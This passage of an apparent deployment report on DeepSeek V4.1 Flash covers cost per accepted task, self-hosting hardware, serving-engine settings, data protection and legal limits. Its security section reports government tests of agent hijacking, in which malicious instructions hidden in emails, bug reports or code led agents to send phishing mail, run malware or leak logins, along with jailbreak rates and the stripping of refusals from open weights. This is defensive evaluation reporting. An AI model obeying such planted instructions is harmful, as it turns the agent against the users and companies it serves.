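Choosing high reasoning effort instead of max cuts the cost by 23% and loses three points. Turning reasoning off saves only another three cents and loses ten more points, so it makes sense only where speed matters more than quality. For the older V4 Pro, turning reasoning off raised the cost per task from $0.85 at high effort to $0.98. An agent that doesn't plan probably takes more steps, and each step resends the whole conversation.

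### The cost per accepted task

If every attempt costs the same to check, then

cost per accepted task = (model cost + checking cost) / success rate.

Suppose that checking a result costs $5, about six minutes of an engineer's time at $50 an hour, and that V4.1 Flash succeeds 70% of the time. Both figures are assumptions. At $0.27 per attempt, each accepted task costs ($0.27 + $5) / 0.70, or about $7.53. A rival that costs $1.04 per attempt, like Grok 4.5, would match that cost if it succeeded about 80% of the time. Above that rate, the rival would cost less per accepted task, even though each attempt costs almost four times as much.

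The break-even point depends heavily on the cost of checking. The next table keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Checking cost per attempt | V4.1 Flash, cost per accepted task | Success rate the $1.04 rival needs |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.39 | Impossible |
| $1 | $1.81 | Impossible |
| $2 | $3.24 | 94% |
| $5 | $7.53 | 80% |
| $20 | $28.96 | 73% |
| $50 | $71.81 | 71% |

If checking a result costs less than about $1.50, V4.1 Flash costs less per finished task than its rival, even if the rival never fails. This favors V4.1 Flash for work that software can check automatically, such as sorting invoices that must match an existing order. When an expert has to read every result, the model's price hardly matters, and a slightly better model is worth its higher price.

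Max effort costs 14 cents more per task than high effort. When checking each attempt costs $5, max is worth the extra money if it raises the success rate from 70% to 72%. DeepSeek's advice to reserve max effort for the hardest tasks can therefore reduce the token bill but raise the total cost.

The formula assumes that the company keeps trying until it has enough accepted results, and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, models tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. Many companies would have an employee do the work after one failed attempt, and the average cost of a task would then be

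model cost + checking cost + (1 − success rate) × cost of doing the task by hand.

A low token price matters less when failed results are expensive to replace. If a manual repair costs $50, V4.1 Flash would cost $20.27 per task ($5.27 + 0.30 × $50), and the $1.04 rival would break even at a success rate of 71.5% instead of 80%.

FrontierCode gives a rough idea of real models' success rates, because it tests whether a project's maintainer would accept a change. The table below combines those rates with each model's average cost per index task. The checking costs are again assumptions, and FrontierCode's tasks may cost more or less than that average.

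| Model | API cost per task | FrontierCode 2.0 | Cost per accepted task, $1 checking | Cost per accepted task, $5 checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | about $0.15 | 27.2% | $4.20 | $18.90 |
| V4.1 Flash, October checkpoint, peak | $0.60 | 28% | $5.70 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.96 | 42% | $4.70 | $14.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10.04 | 46% | $24.00 | $32.70 |

V4.1 Flash isn't the cheapest in either case. GPT-6.1 Terra costs 36 cents more per attempt but succeeds one and a half times as often, so each finished task costs less. Off-peak, V4.1 Flash would cost about $18.90 with $5 of checking, the same as Muse Ember. On easier work, where all four models succeed most of the time, Terra's advantage over the cheaper models would shrink. The table also shows that Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the four at programming, is too expensive for this kind of work unless failures are very costly.

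None of these figures includes the cost of mistakes that the checker misses. If 2% of accepted repairs contained a hidden fault and each fault later cost $500 to fix, that would add an average of $10 to every accepted repair, more than the $7.53 the repair itself cost in the first example. A company would also have to pay for legal and security reviews. If it ran the model itself, it would pay for GPUs and staff instead of the API.

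Many companies don't collect the figures these formulas need. In the July survey that Franzen cites, more than half of the enterprises did not rigorously track their AI costs. The survey also found that 12% had not yet dealt with memory limits, such as the space available for the KV cache, and a further 7% were unaware of them. A company without these figures might choose V4.1 Flash for its price of $0.003 and never find out how often it paid that rate.

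## What it takes to run the model on one's own hardware

A company can run V4.1 Flash on two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs or four older H200s, if the server also has about 200 GB of free RAM. Saving money this way is harder, because DeepSeek's API is so cheap that rented GPUs would have to be in use almost constantly to match its off-peak price.

### How the model reads a prompt

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. V4.1 Flash has 40 layers. In most models, every token of the prompt goes through every layer, because processing later tokens requires the entries that each layer adds to the KV cache.

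The first 20 layers of V4.1 Flash process the whole prompt, and their final output supplies the long-range cache for the other 20. Those last 20 layers process only the final 128 tokens of the prompt, because every layer also keeps a local record of the most recent 128 tokens and the model can't start generating output without it. Since only half the layers process most of the prompt, the model uses 8 billion active parameters on input and 16 billion on output.

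The percentage of computation saved increases with the amount of new text. If one step is one token passing through one layer, a new document of 100,000 tokens takes 100,000 × 20 + 128 × 20 steps, or about 2 million, instead of 4 million, a saving of about 50%. When the billing agent adds a 500-token test result to a conversation already in the cache, the model takes 12,560 steps instead of 20,000, a saving of only 37%.

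Even that smaller saving relies on an approximation, because DeepSeek goes back only 128 tokens, which gives a slightly different result from an exact calculation. Each layer's local record depends on the records in the layers below it, so an exact calculation for the last 20 layers would have to go back 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens. Processing the 500-token test result would then take 61,200 steps, three times as many as in an ordinary model.

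Long sessions also slow the model down very little. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, computation per output token rises by only a quarter when the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

### Why a million-token session needs less than a gigabyte

Only four of the 40 layers write to the long-range cache. The first two layers use only their local records, and the remaining 34 read what the four store. Three of the four combine every two tokens into one entry, and the fourth stores one entry per token, so the cache holds 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token.

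DeepSeek also stores the entries as four-bit numbers, and it trained the model to work with the coarser rounding. The sizes in its report work out to exactly 890 bytes per token.

| Part of one cache entry | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 512 numbers of four bits | 256 |
| 32 scaling factors for these numbers | 32 |
| Search key, 128 numbers of four bits | 64 |
| 4 scaling factors for the key | 4 |
| Total per entry | 356 |
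| Total per token (2.5 entries) | 890 |

A session of a million tokens therefore needs 0.89 GB, compared with about 3.6 GB for V4 Flash.

A company that uses vLLM should plan for more cache memory per token than DeepSeek's figure. According to vLLM's deployment guide, each GPU in a group of four H200s has about 41 GB of cache, enough for about 20 million tokens. If each GPU keeps a full copy of the cache, that is nearly 2,100 bytes per token, more than twice DeepSeek's figure. One likely reason is that vLLM stores the cache in eight-bit numbers, as its standard settings for Blackwell GPUs do and its H200 settings may do too. Even so, the cache has room for 20 sessions of the maximum length, or 200 sessions of 100,000 tokens.

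The company also has to decide how long to keep the cache. DeepSeek keeps the long-range part on SSDs or in RAM for at least 72 hours, so an agent that stops on Friday evening can usually continue on Monday morning without processing its whole context again. Storing a thousand sessions of 500,000 tokens each would take 445 GB by DeepSeek's figure and about a terabyte by vLLM's. Both vLLM and SGLang can move older cache entries from the GPUs to cheaper memory.

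### Why the weights take up most of the memory

The weights take up 511 GB, as much as the caches of 574 sessions of a million tokens each, by DeepSeek's figure. The server has to load the weights before it can answer any requests, and they take up the same space however many users it has.

| Part of the model | Size |
|---|---|
| Experts, of which each token uses only a few | 279 GB |
| Engram lookup memory | 197 GB |
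| Scaling factors for the compressed numbers | 24 GB |
| Attention and other shared parts | 7 GB |
| Input and output vocabulary | 4 GB |

For each token, every layer of the model uses six of 384 experts (separate blocks of parameters), plus one that all tokens share. This keeps computation low but doesn't save memory, because the next token may require different experts.

Engram is easier to move. At two of the 40 layers, the model takes the last two, three and four tokens, turns each group into eight addresses and fetches the rows stored there. It reads 48 rows per token, or about 12 kilobytes out of 197 GB. The addresses depend only on the text, so the server can start fetching rows before the layer uses them.

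Ordinary RAM is fast enough for the Engram tables. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), the paper that introduced Engram, DeepSeek's researchers moved a table with 100 billion parameters out of GPU memory and measured an overhead of less than 3%. Moving the tables doesn't change the model's answers, and it leaves about 314 GB of weights on the GPUs.

Companies that run V4 Flash may still find V4.1 Flash too big for their servers, because it has more than two and a half times as many parameters, counting Engram. V4 Flash's weights should take about 150 GB if most of its 284 billion parameters use four bits each. V4.1 Flash needs about 2.7 GB less cache per million tokens, so a server would have to cache about 135 million tokens before V4.1 Flash used less memory in total. A large host can reach that level, but a company with a few dozen users probably won't.

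### Which GPUs can run it

vLLM's developers and users have tried the model on several kinds of server. The table shows the smallest groups of GPUs in their guide, all with Engram in ordinary RAM.

| GPUs | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 Nvidia B200, B300, GB200 or GB300 | Works |
| 4 Nvidia H200 | Works |
| 2 AMD MI355X | Works |
| 2 AMD MI325X | Works, but leaves less room for the cache |
| 4 AMD MI300X | Works |
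| 2 AMD MI300X | Doesn't start, about 15 GB short |
| 1 GB300 in a DGX Station, a desk-side computer | Works, with some of the experts in RAM too |

Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* confirms the two main Nvidia options. The company ran its own tests of V4.1 Flash on two B200s, two B300s and four H200s.

General memory calculators can greatly overestimate the memory needed, and a company that sells GPUs has little reason to correct them. A calculator that assumed 16-bit numbers for all 748 billion parameters would give about 1,500 GB, three times the model's real size. vLLM's guide lists a minimum of 614 GB of GPU memory, the full file size plus a fifth, but four H200s can run the model with 564 GB because Engram doesn't have to be on the GPUs. Before ordering hardware, a buyer should look for a tested set-up with the same GPU, number of GPUs and context length.

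Some servers that ran V4 Flash comfortably can't run V4.1 Flash the same way. HelixML, which serves open models on its own machines, runs two copies of a model on a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, using four for each copy. This lets it restart or test one copy while the other answers requests. In *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026), published on launch day, HelixML calculated that the weights were about 100 GB too large for four of these GPUs. One copy would fit on all eight, but there would be no second copy to answer requests during a restart.

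Moving Engram to RAM might solve this. In vLLM's set-up for four H200s, about 349 GB stays on the GPUs. HelixML's four cards have 411 GB in total, which would leave about 62 GB for the cache and everything else, slightly less than the company had planned for. HelixML also needed a serving engine that supported the new design on its type of GPU.

The DGX Station needs the fewest GPUs for trying the model, but it is slow. It generated 90 tokens per second for one user and about 420 per second in total for 16 users. The first start with new settings took 75 to 90 minutes while the software tuned itself, and later starts took about seven minutes.

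### How well vLLM and SGLang support it

In late October, vLLM was the easier choice because a normal release (0.31.0) could run the model. No SGLang release supported the model yet, so SGLang offered a preview image, a ready-made package of the software for testing. Some AMD GPUs still needed an unreleased build of vLLM.

The two engines treat the same request differently.

| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
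| Reasoning, if the request doesn't mention it | On, at effort 50 | Off |
| "Low" effort | 25 | 50 |
| "High" effort | 50 | 75 |
| Name of the tool-call parser | `deepseek_v41` | `deepseekv41` |

SGLang has the same effort levels as DeepSeek's API but a different default. A company that moved from the API to SGLang without changing its software could end up running the model with no reasoning, which lowers the October checkpoint's score on the Intelligence Index by about ten points. Sending an effort setting with each request prevents this.

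vLLM has the opposite default, so if the output token limit is low, the model may spend all its tokens on reasoning and return an empty answer. Raising the limit or turning reasoning off can prevent this.

SGLang has several versions of its tool-call parser, which translates the model's commands for the scaffold. The company has to select the new version because the one for the older V4 models can't parse V4.1's commands. With the old parser, the billing agent's command to run the tests appears as raw markup in the answer, and the tests don't run.

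Identical requests can also produce different answers. An SGLang server processes requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly change the results of the calculations. A small difference can change one word, which can then change the rest of the answer. SGLang has a mode that prevents this for other models but does not allow it with V4.1 Flash. The billing agent might therefore fix a bug at night and fail on the same bug during the day, so a single run is weak evidence that a change of settings helped or hurt.

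Heavy use can expose other faults. The model has a small extra module called DSpark that speeds up writing by guessing the next five tokens, which the main model then checks together. Artificial Analysis turned off one DSpark option in a B200 test because the option crashed vLLM on B300 and GB300 GPUs when many users sent requests at once. The settings in vLLM's guide turn this option on for Nvidia GPUs whenever DSpark is in use. A company should therefore test its server with the most simultaneous requests it expects.

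vLLM's developers took their measurements with the September checkpoint. The October weights have the same size and design, so they should fit and run equally well, but the developers hadn't repeated the tests.

### Where the memory savings could cause errors

DeepSeek's warning about errors in untested conditions concerns two parts of the design, the selection of cache entries and the approximate local records.

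For each new token, each layer reads only the latest 128 tokens and 512 cache entries that a quick search has selected as relevant. In the last 20 layers, the first search covers the whole text and also picks 2,048 blocks of eight entries. The four later searches cover only these blocks, which hold at most 16,384 entries.

The blocks can cover all of a text of up to 16,384 tokens, but only 1.6% of a million-token text. Suppose an appendix to a contract contains an exception worded differently from the clause it changes. If the first search misses the appendix, the later searches can't find it either. The model may still answer correctly, because the first 20 layers run their own searches and may have picked up the exception. A trial with short documents can't reveal errors caused by such misses.

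The second risk arises when an agent resumes an old session. DeepSeek's service keeps the local records for only minutes, because they are large and usually useless once the next turn begins. If they have been deleted, the server rebuilds them approximately from the last 128 tokens, whereas an exact calculation for all 40 layers would need 5,120. The rebuilt records also depend on where the stored text ends, so the model can be in a slightly different state when the same conversation resumes after a break. The last 20 layers use the same shortcut on every request, and DeepSeek simulated it during training so the model could adapt.

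HelixML recommends running the same long tasks with nothing cached, with everything cached, and with only the long-range part cached. If the third setup gives worse results, the approximation is the likely cause.

Companies that run the model themselves can test the effect of the shortcut in the last 20 layers more directly than API customers can. vLLM and SGLang both have a setting that turns the shortcut off, which requires more computation. If a long task fails with the shortcut and succeeds without it in repeated runs, the company has found a case that DeepSeek's tests missed.

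The engines' own tests are not very reassuring here. vLLM's developers moved cached text out of GPU memory and back six times, and the answers matched the originals each time. But they limited the text to 16,384 tokens, a length too short for the later searches to miss anything.

### How much work a GPU can do

The cost of running the model depends on how many people use it at once. A GPU has to read the model's weights from memory to produce a token, but one read can serve many requests. Larger batches of requests therefore lower the cost per token but make each user wait longer. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a test of another model in which raising each user's speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

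To compare GPUs fairly, SemiAnalysis measures each one at 50 tokens per second per user. Its agent test replays real Claude Code and Codex sessions. In runs with DeepSeek's V4 models, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*.

The next table combines the September results for V4.1 Flash from SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* with the hourly costs in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*. Dividing the hourly cost by the cost per token gives the approximate number of tokens each GPU processed. Most of these tokens are cached input.

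| GPU | Cost per million tokens | Cost per GPU-hour | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $0.004 | $2.26 | 157,000 |
| GB300 | $0.006 | $2.31 | 107,000 |
| MI355X | $0.006 | $1.50 | 69,000 |
| GB200 | $0.015 | $1.86 | 34,000 |

V4.1 Flash is cheap to run compared with other large open-weight models. On the MI355X, V4 Pro cost $0.018 per million tokens, GLM-5.3 $0.024 and Kimi K3 $0.063.

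An ordinary company would probably pay more than this. The hourly figures are SemiAnalysis's estimates of what a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, pays to own and run a GPU. At least some of the tests also used an assumed success rate for DSpark's guesses, 3.51 tokens per step, instead of checking real guesses. SGLang's developers found that the guesses succeed less often in agent sessions than in mathematics or programming.

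Software can matter as much as the GPU. The GB200 result came from SGLang and the other three from vLLM, which may explain part of the large gap between the GB200 and the GB300. HelixML's *SGLang vs DwarfStar vs vLLM+DSpark* reports that changing the engine and its set-up raised V4 Flash's total output from 122 to 947 tokens per second on the same eight GPUs. SGLang's developers advise against overriding the engine's automatic choices, saying that doing so is the most common cause of disappointing speed.

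A server produces far fewer tokens per second when it is lightly used. Lambda, which rents out GPUs, tested V4 Flash on a B200 server with 32 requests at a time and measured 1,222 output tokens per second. An older H100 server produced 1,262 in the same test, which suggests that 32 requests were too few to keep the newer GPUs busy.

### When running the model costs less than the API

Renting eight GPUs at an assumed $4 an hour each costs $23,360 for a 730-hour month. At DeepSeek's off-peak price of $0.60 per million output tokens, the same money buys 39 billion tokens. To generate that many, the eight GPUs would need to average 14,800 output tokens per second throughout the month, which is 12 times what Lambda's B200 server produced with the older model.

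But this estimate leaves out input, which the API also charges for. We can include it by assuming that 99% of the input in SemiAnalysis' median request comes from the cache, which is close to the highest median rate SemiAnalysis considers possible in its test.

| One request | Tokens | Off-peak API cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 87,120 | $0.00026 |
| New input | 880 | $0.00013 |
| Output | 413 | $0.00025 |
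| Total | 88,413 | $0.00064 |

At this price, $23,360 buys about 36 million requests, with 15 billion output tokens instead of 39 billion. Counting tokens of all kinds, the API costs $0.0073 per million tokens off-peak and $0.0145 at peak. If eight B300s ran nonstop at the speed SemiAnalysis measured, they could process 3.3 trillion tokens a month, which would cost about $23,900 through the API off-peak.

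The company also needs spare GPUs and someone to look after the server. The table includes two spare GPUs and 80 hours of an engineer's time at $50 an hour, both of which are assumptions. It shows how busy the eight working GPUs would have to be for the cost of running the model to match the API's price.

| Eight B300s | Monthly cost | Load needed, off-peak price | Load needed, peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
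| Rented at $4 | $23,360 | 98% | 49% |
| Rented, with spares and staff | $33,200 | Impossible | 69% |
| Owned at $2.26 | $13,200 | 55% | 28% |
| Owned, with spares and staff | $20,500 | 86% | 43% |

Few companies can keep their GPUs that busy. If employees use agents only during a 40-hour week, the average load can't exceed 24%, which is lower than the load needed in any row. A company could fill the nights and weekends with work that can wait, but in most time zones much of that work would qualify for DeepSeek's off-peak price anyway. With an even load all week, the owned GPUs in the last row would need to be about 71% busy.

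A smaller set-up lowers the monthly bill but not the required load per GPU. Two B300s at $4 an hour each cost $5,840 a month, a quarter as much as eight, and do about a quarter of the work. Spares and staff make up a larger share of the cost, because keeping a second pair of GPUs as a spare doubles the rent and the engineer's hours hardly fall.

The required loads are rough estimates. A few very long answers raise the average output above the median, so the whole workload would probably cost somewhat more through the API than in the example. Software improvements since September may also have made the GPUs more productive. But SemiAnalysis measured costs at 50 tokens per second per user, and DeepSeek's API is about four times as fast. Matching that speed would require smaller batches and more GPUs.

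A company that can't send its data to DeepSeek has to compare its own server with other hosts, some of which charge much more for cached input. At CoreWeave's October prices, the same requests would cost about $0.035 per million tokens, nearly five times DeepSeek's off-peak price. Eight rented B300s, with spares and staff, would then break even at a load of about 29%, slightly more than they could reach if used only 40 hours a week.

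## Security, data protection and legal restrictions

DeepSeek's own API sends everything to China, which is the main data-protection problem with V4.1 Flash. A company can avoid this by running the weights itself or by choosing a host in another country. The main security problem is how easily agents built on the model might be turned against their users. This problem lies in the weights, so it remains wherever the model runs. US government testers found that agents built on earlier DeepSeek models were much easier to turn than agents built on American ones. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of V4.1 Flash.

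### What DeepSeek may do with a customer's data

DeepSeek collects, processes and stores personal data in China, according to the privacy policy it last updated on 10 February (DeepSeek, 2026). It keeps what customers type for as long as they have an account. It may keep the data longer to meet a legal duty or for a business interest, such as improving its services, so there is no fixed date for deletion.

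DeepSeek's policies leave it unclear whether the company trains on API data. The privacy policy lists training among the purposes for which DeepSeek uses personal data. The general terms of use, updated on 27 March 2026, also cover the API (DeepSeek, 2026). They allow DeepSeek to use inputs and outputs to improve its technology "to a minimal extent" after encrypting them and removing anything that identifies a person. Customers can refuse by turning off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. The separate API terms, last changed in January 2025, do not mention training or how long DeepSeek keeps API data (DeepSeek, 2025).

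The API terms override the general terms only where the two conflict, so the permission to train probably extends to the API. The chatbot and the API share one account, so the training setting may well cover both. A company should turn it off and ask DeepSeek to confirm in writing that it applies to API requests. Removing names protects the people in a billing file but not the company's source code, which may contain no names.

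DeepSeek also tells customers not to send it sensitive personal data, including data about health, ethnic origin, religion or children. Hospitals and schools therefore cannot use the API for much of their work.

The EU has not recognised China as a country that protects personal data adequately, so a European company that sends its customers' data there needs a data-processing contract and extra legal safeguards. DeepSeek promises "appropriate safeguards" where the law requires them, but its API terms don't include a data-processing contract. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that people who use the chatbot send their data directly to a Chinese company with no European establishment, which makes enforcement difficult. Regulators can take action much more easily against a European company that uses the API than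 against DeepSeek.

### What the contract promises

DeepSeek's standard contract gives a business little protection. DeepSeek provides the API "as is" and doesn't guarantee that it will be secure, accurate or available. It limits its total liability to what the customer spent on the service in the previous 12 months. A company that ran 100,000 billing repairs at 5.3 cents each in that period could therefore recover at most $5,300, even if a data leak at DeepSeek cost it $500,000. The terms also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, unless both sides agree otherwise.

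Mainland Chinese law governs disputes, and the customer has to sue in the court for the district of DeepSeek's registered office, in Hangzhou. DeepSeek may suspend or close an account without notice if it decides the customer has broken its rules.

The terms require a person to review any output that a company uses for an important decision about someone, such as one on credit, employment, housing or insurance. This adds a cost to each decision, even where software could have done the checking. Companies that publish the model's output have to label it as AI-generated. The terms also prohibit inputs that need an export licence, which could exclude an aerospace supplier's technical drawings.

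Large customers often ask for independent audits to make up for weak contract terms. The University of Alberta's *DeepSeek: Privacy and Security Assessment* found no public record that DeepSeek undergoes regular outside security audits or has certified its compliance with ISO 27001, a widely used security standard. A company that spends a few thousand dollars a year has little power to negotiate better terms.

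All these terms apply to DeepSeek's service. The MIT licence on the weights has none of these duties, though it gives no warranty either.

### Rulings by regulators and bans on government use

Data-protection authorities began asking DeepSeek about its data practices in January 2025, as Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025) reported. Several authorities and governments then acted against DeepSeek.

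| Date | Who acted | Decision | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Italy's data-protection authority | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Chatbot |
| 31 January 2025 | Governor of Texas | Banned DeepSeek from state government devices | Chatbot app |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia's Department of Home Affairs | Ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services | Chatbot and API, possibly the weights |
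| 15 February 2025 | South Korea's privacy regulator | Had new downloads suspended until late April | Chatbot app |
| 27 June 2025 | Berlin's data-protection commissioner | Reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | Chatbot app |
| December 2025 | US Congress | Told the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek, and barred contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon | API and weights |

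The data-protection rulings concern the chatbot, but the reasoning behind some of them also applies to the API. Berlin's commissioner objected that DeepSeek sent personal data to China without adequate protection, and API requests go to China too. These rulings don't affect a company that runs the weights on its own servers.

The government bans bind public bodies and some of their suppliers. The American defence law is the strictest for suppliers because it covers AI that DeepSeek developed, wherever it runs, so a defence contractor can't avoid it by downloading the weights. A broader proposal, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, was still a bill in October 2025, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Companies with public customers should check the current rules and their own contracts before starting a trial, since a ban would make the rest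 of the evaluation pointless.

### The US government's tests in 2025

The most detailed security tests of DeepSeek's models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026, CAISI was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

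In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results.

| Test | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Following an attacker's instructions | 12 times as likely (R1-0528) | – |
| Answering openly malicious requests, with a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
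| Repeating misleading Chinese government narratives | Four times as many | – |
| Cost of similar performance | – | 35% less (one model) |

The first row, on agent hijacking, matters most to a company that uses agents. CAISI defines hijacking as an attack that puts malicious instructions into material the agent will read, such as an email, a website or source code. For example, the billing agent might read a customer's bug report containing an instruction to send out a password. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

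The ratio doesn't show how often a DeepSeek agent would be hijacked. If the American models followed 1% of the malicious instructions, R1-0528 would have followed about 12%, and if they followed 5%, R1-0528 would have followed about 60%. Either rate would be too high for an agent that can make payments without approval.

A jailbreak is a request worded to get a model to answer something it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks are a greater risk for a public chatbot than for a program that sorts invoices, because a stranger could get harmful content out of the chatbot and publish it under the company's name.

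V3.1's political slant was stronger in Chinese than in English. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the model agreed with misleading Chinese government claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The weights ran locally in these tests, so the slant came from the model, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. It would hardly affect a coding agent, but a company that wants summaries of news about Taiwan should test for it in every language it uses.

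CAISI compared the total cost of reaching similar performance on 13 benchmarks. GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1, even though DeepSeek's list prices were lower. Both models and their prices are now out of date.

CAISI is not a neutral party. The Trump administration told CAISI in its AI plan to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But the security gaps are too large to dismiss for that reason, and CAISI's next evaluation of DeepSeek included a finding in the company's favour.

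### Tests of the V4 generation

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro and found it cheaper to use on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price. Across the seven benchmarks, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Its price for new input was more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's, but its output price was lower and its cached input price was a fifth as high.

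CAISI also judged V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models. To estimate this, it treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimated each model's score from the results, using a scale on which 200 more points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four.

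V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 on DeepSeek's own benchmarks. It fell behind on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including a private one in which models rewrite programs in another language, where it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. This is a reason to give private tests more weight when judging V4.1 Flash too.

The V4 Pro evaluation had no security tests, but two months later CAISI included DeepSeek V4 as a comparison in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Agents worked in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained attacks. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks and used whichever worked best against each model. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than the other open-weight models it tested, including DeepSeek V4, but easier to hijack than the closed American models when attackers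 could keep refining their attacks.

A Chinese open-weight model can therefore resist known attacks well, though DeepSeek's V4 generation was probably not the best choice for such resistance. A company that wants an open-weight model for an agent that reads email from outside the company should also test a recent GLM model.

CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and warned that tests through the developers' APIs could give different results, especially on security. This warning has mattered more since November 2026, when DeepSeek added an optional safety check for inputs and outputs to its API. Ubicloud, a cloud company whose safety study included DeepSeek V4, excludes requests that a provider blocks before they reach the model, because those blocks are not evidence of how the model behaves. A company that moves from the API to its own servers loses DeepSeek's safety check and may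 need another.

In early December, NIST's list of its work included an assessment of GLM-5.3 but none of V4.1 Flash. The results for older DeepSeek models are a reason for caution, but V4.1 Flash has a new architecture and new training, so it could be better or worse. Until someone tests it, companies should assume that an attacker can hijack it. They can limit the damage by giving an agent access only to the files it needs and by requiring a person to approve payments and messages to outsiders.

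### Which risks remain on private servers

Running the weights privately solves most of the data problems and few of the security ones.

| Risk | DeepSeek's API | Host outside China | Own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek stores data in China | Yes | No | No |
| Supplier trains on the data | Possible, with an opt-out | Depends on the contract | No |
| Low liability cap and Chinese courts | Yes | Depends on the contract | No contract with DeepSeek |
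| Supplier cuts off access | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attackers hijack the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Politically slanted answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer bans AI made by DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company that uses a host should find out who owns the host and where its servers are. StreamLake, one of the cheapest hosts in October, belongs to the Chinese company Kuaishou. A marketplace that automatically picks the lowest price could therefore send a buyer's data to a Chinese company even if the buyer had avoided DeepSeek's API.

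The weights are a file of numbers and can't send data anywhere by themselves, but an agent that uses them can leak data if it has internet access and someone hijacks it. The model could also have hidden behaviour, which nobody can rule out by inspecting hundreds of billions of parameters. A company can reduce both risks by blocking the agent's connections to all but a few approved addresses.

Private servers also bring a risk that the API doesn't have. CAISI notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. An employee who can change the weights could stop the model from refusing harmful requests, so the company has to control who has that access. It also has to protect its own logs, which may contain the customer data it didn't want to send to China.

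### Export rules that could affect supply

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad. It doesn't cover access through websites, apps or APIs, and it exempts technology that developers have already published as open source.

Both ways of using V4.1 Flash therefore seem safe under the draft. DeepSeek has already published the weights of both checkpoints, and foreign customers could keep using the API. Access to future models is less certain. The draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, but DeepSeek might still need a licence before publishing the weights of V4.1 Pro, which could delay their release. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that companies must register exports of the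 listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

American sanctions on DeepSeek would be more disruptive. The API terms make the customer alone responsible for complying with export controls and sanctions. If the US government forbade dealings with DeepSeek, American customers might have to stop paying for the API at once. Weights already downloaded would still run, but the wording of the ban would determine whether a company could legally use them. American hosts might also stop offering the model as a precaution. A company that depends on V4.1 Flash should keep its own copy of the weights and have a second, already tested model.

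### Accusations that DeepSeek trained on rivals' outputs

American developers have accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI did so in January 2025. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of these exchanges, less than 1%, to DeepSeek.

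In a statement included in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek acknowledged that web pages used to train V3-Base, an older model, contained text generated by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such text deliberately. The statement doesn't address Anthropic's later accusation, and neither shows what DeepSeek used to train V4.1 Flash.

The legal risk for users seems low, whether they use the API or run the weights themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid their customers to train competing models on their outputs, but a company that only uses V4.1 Flash hasn't broken those terms, because DeepSeek would have been the customer. A copyright claim would also be difficult, since American law generally doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without human authorship. The greater danger is that the accusations against DeepSeek lead to sanctions or cause hosts to drop the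 model.

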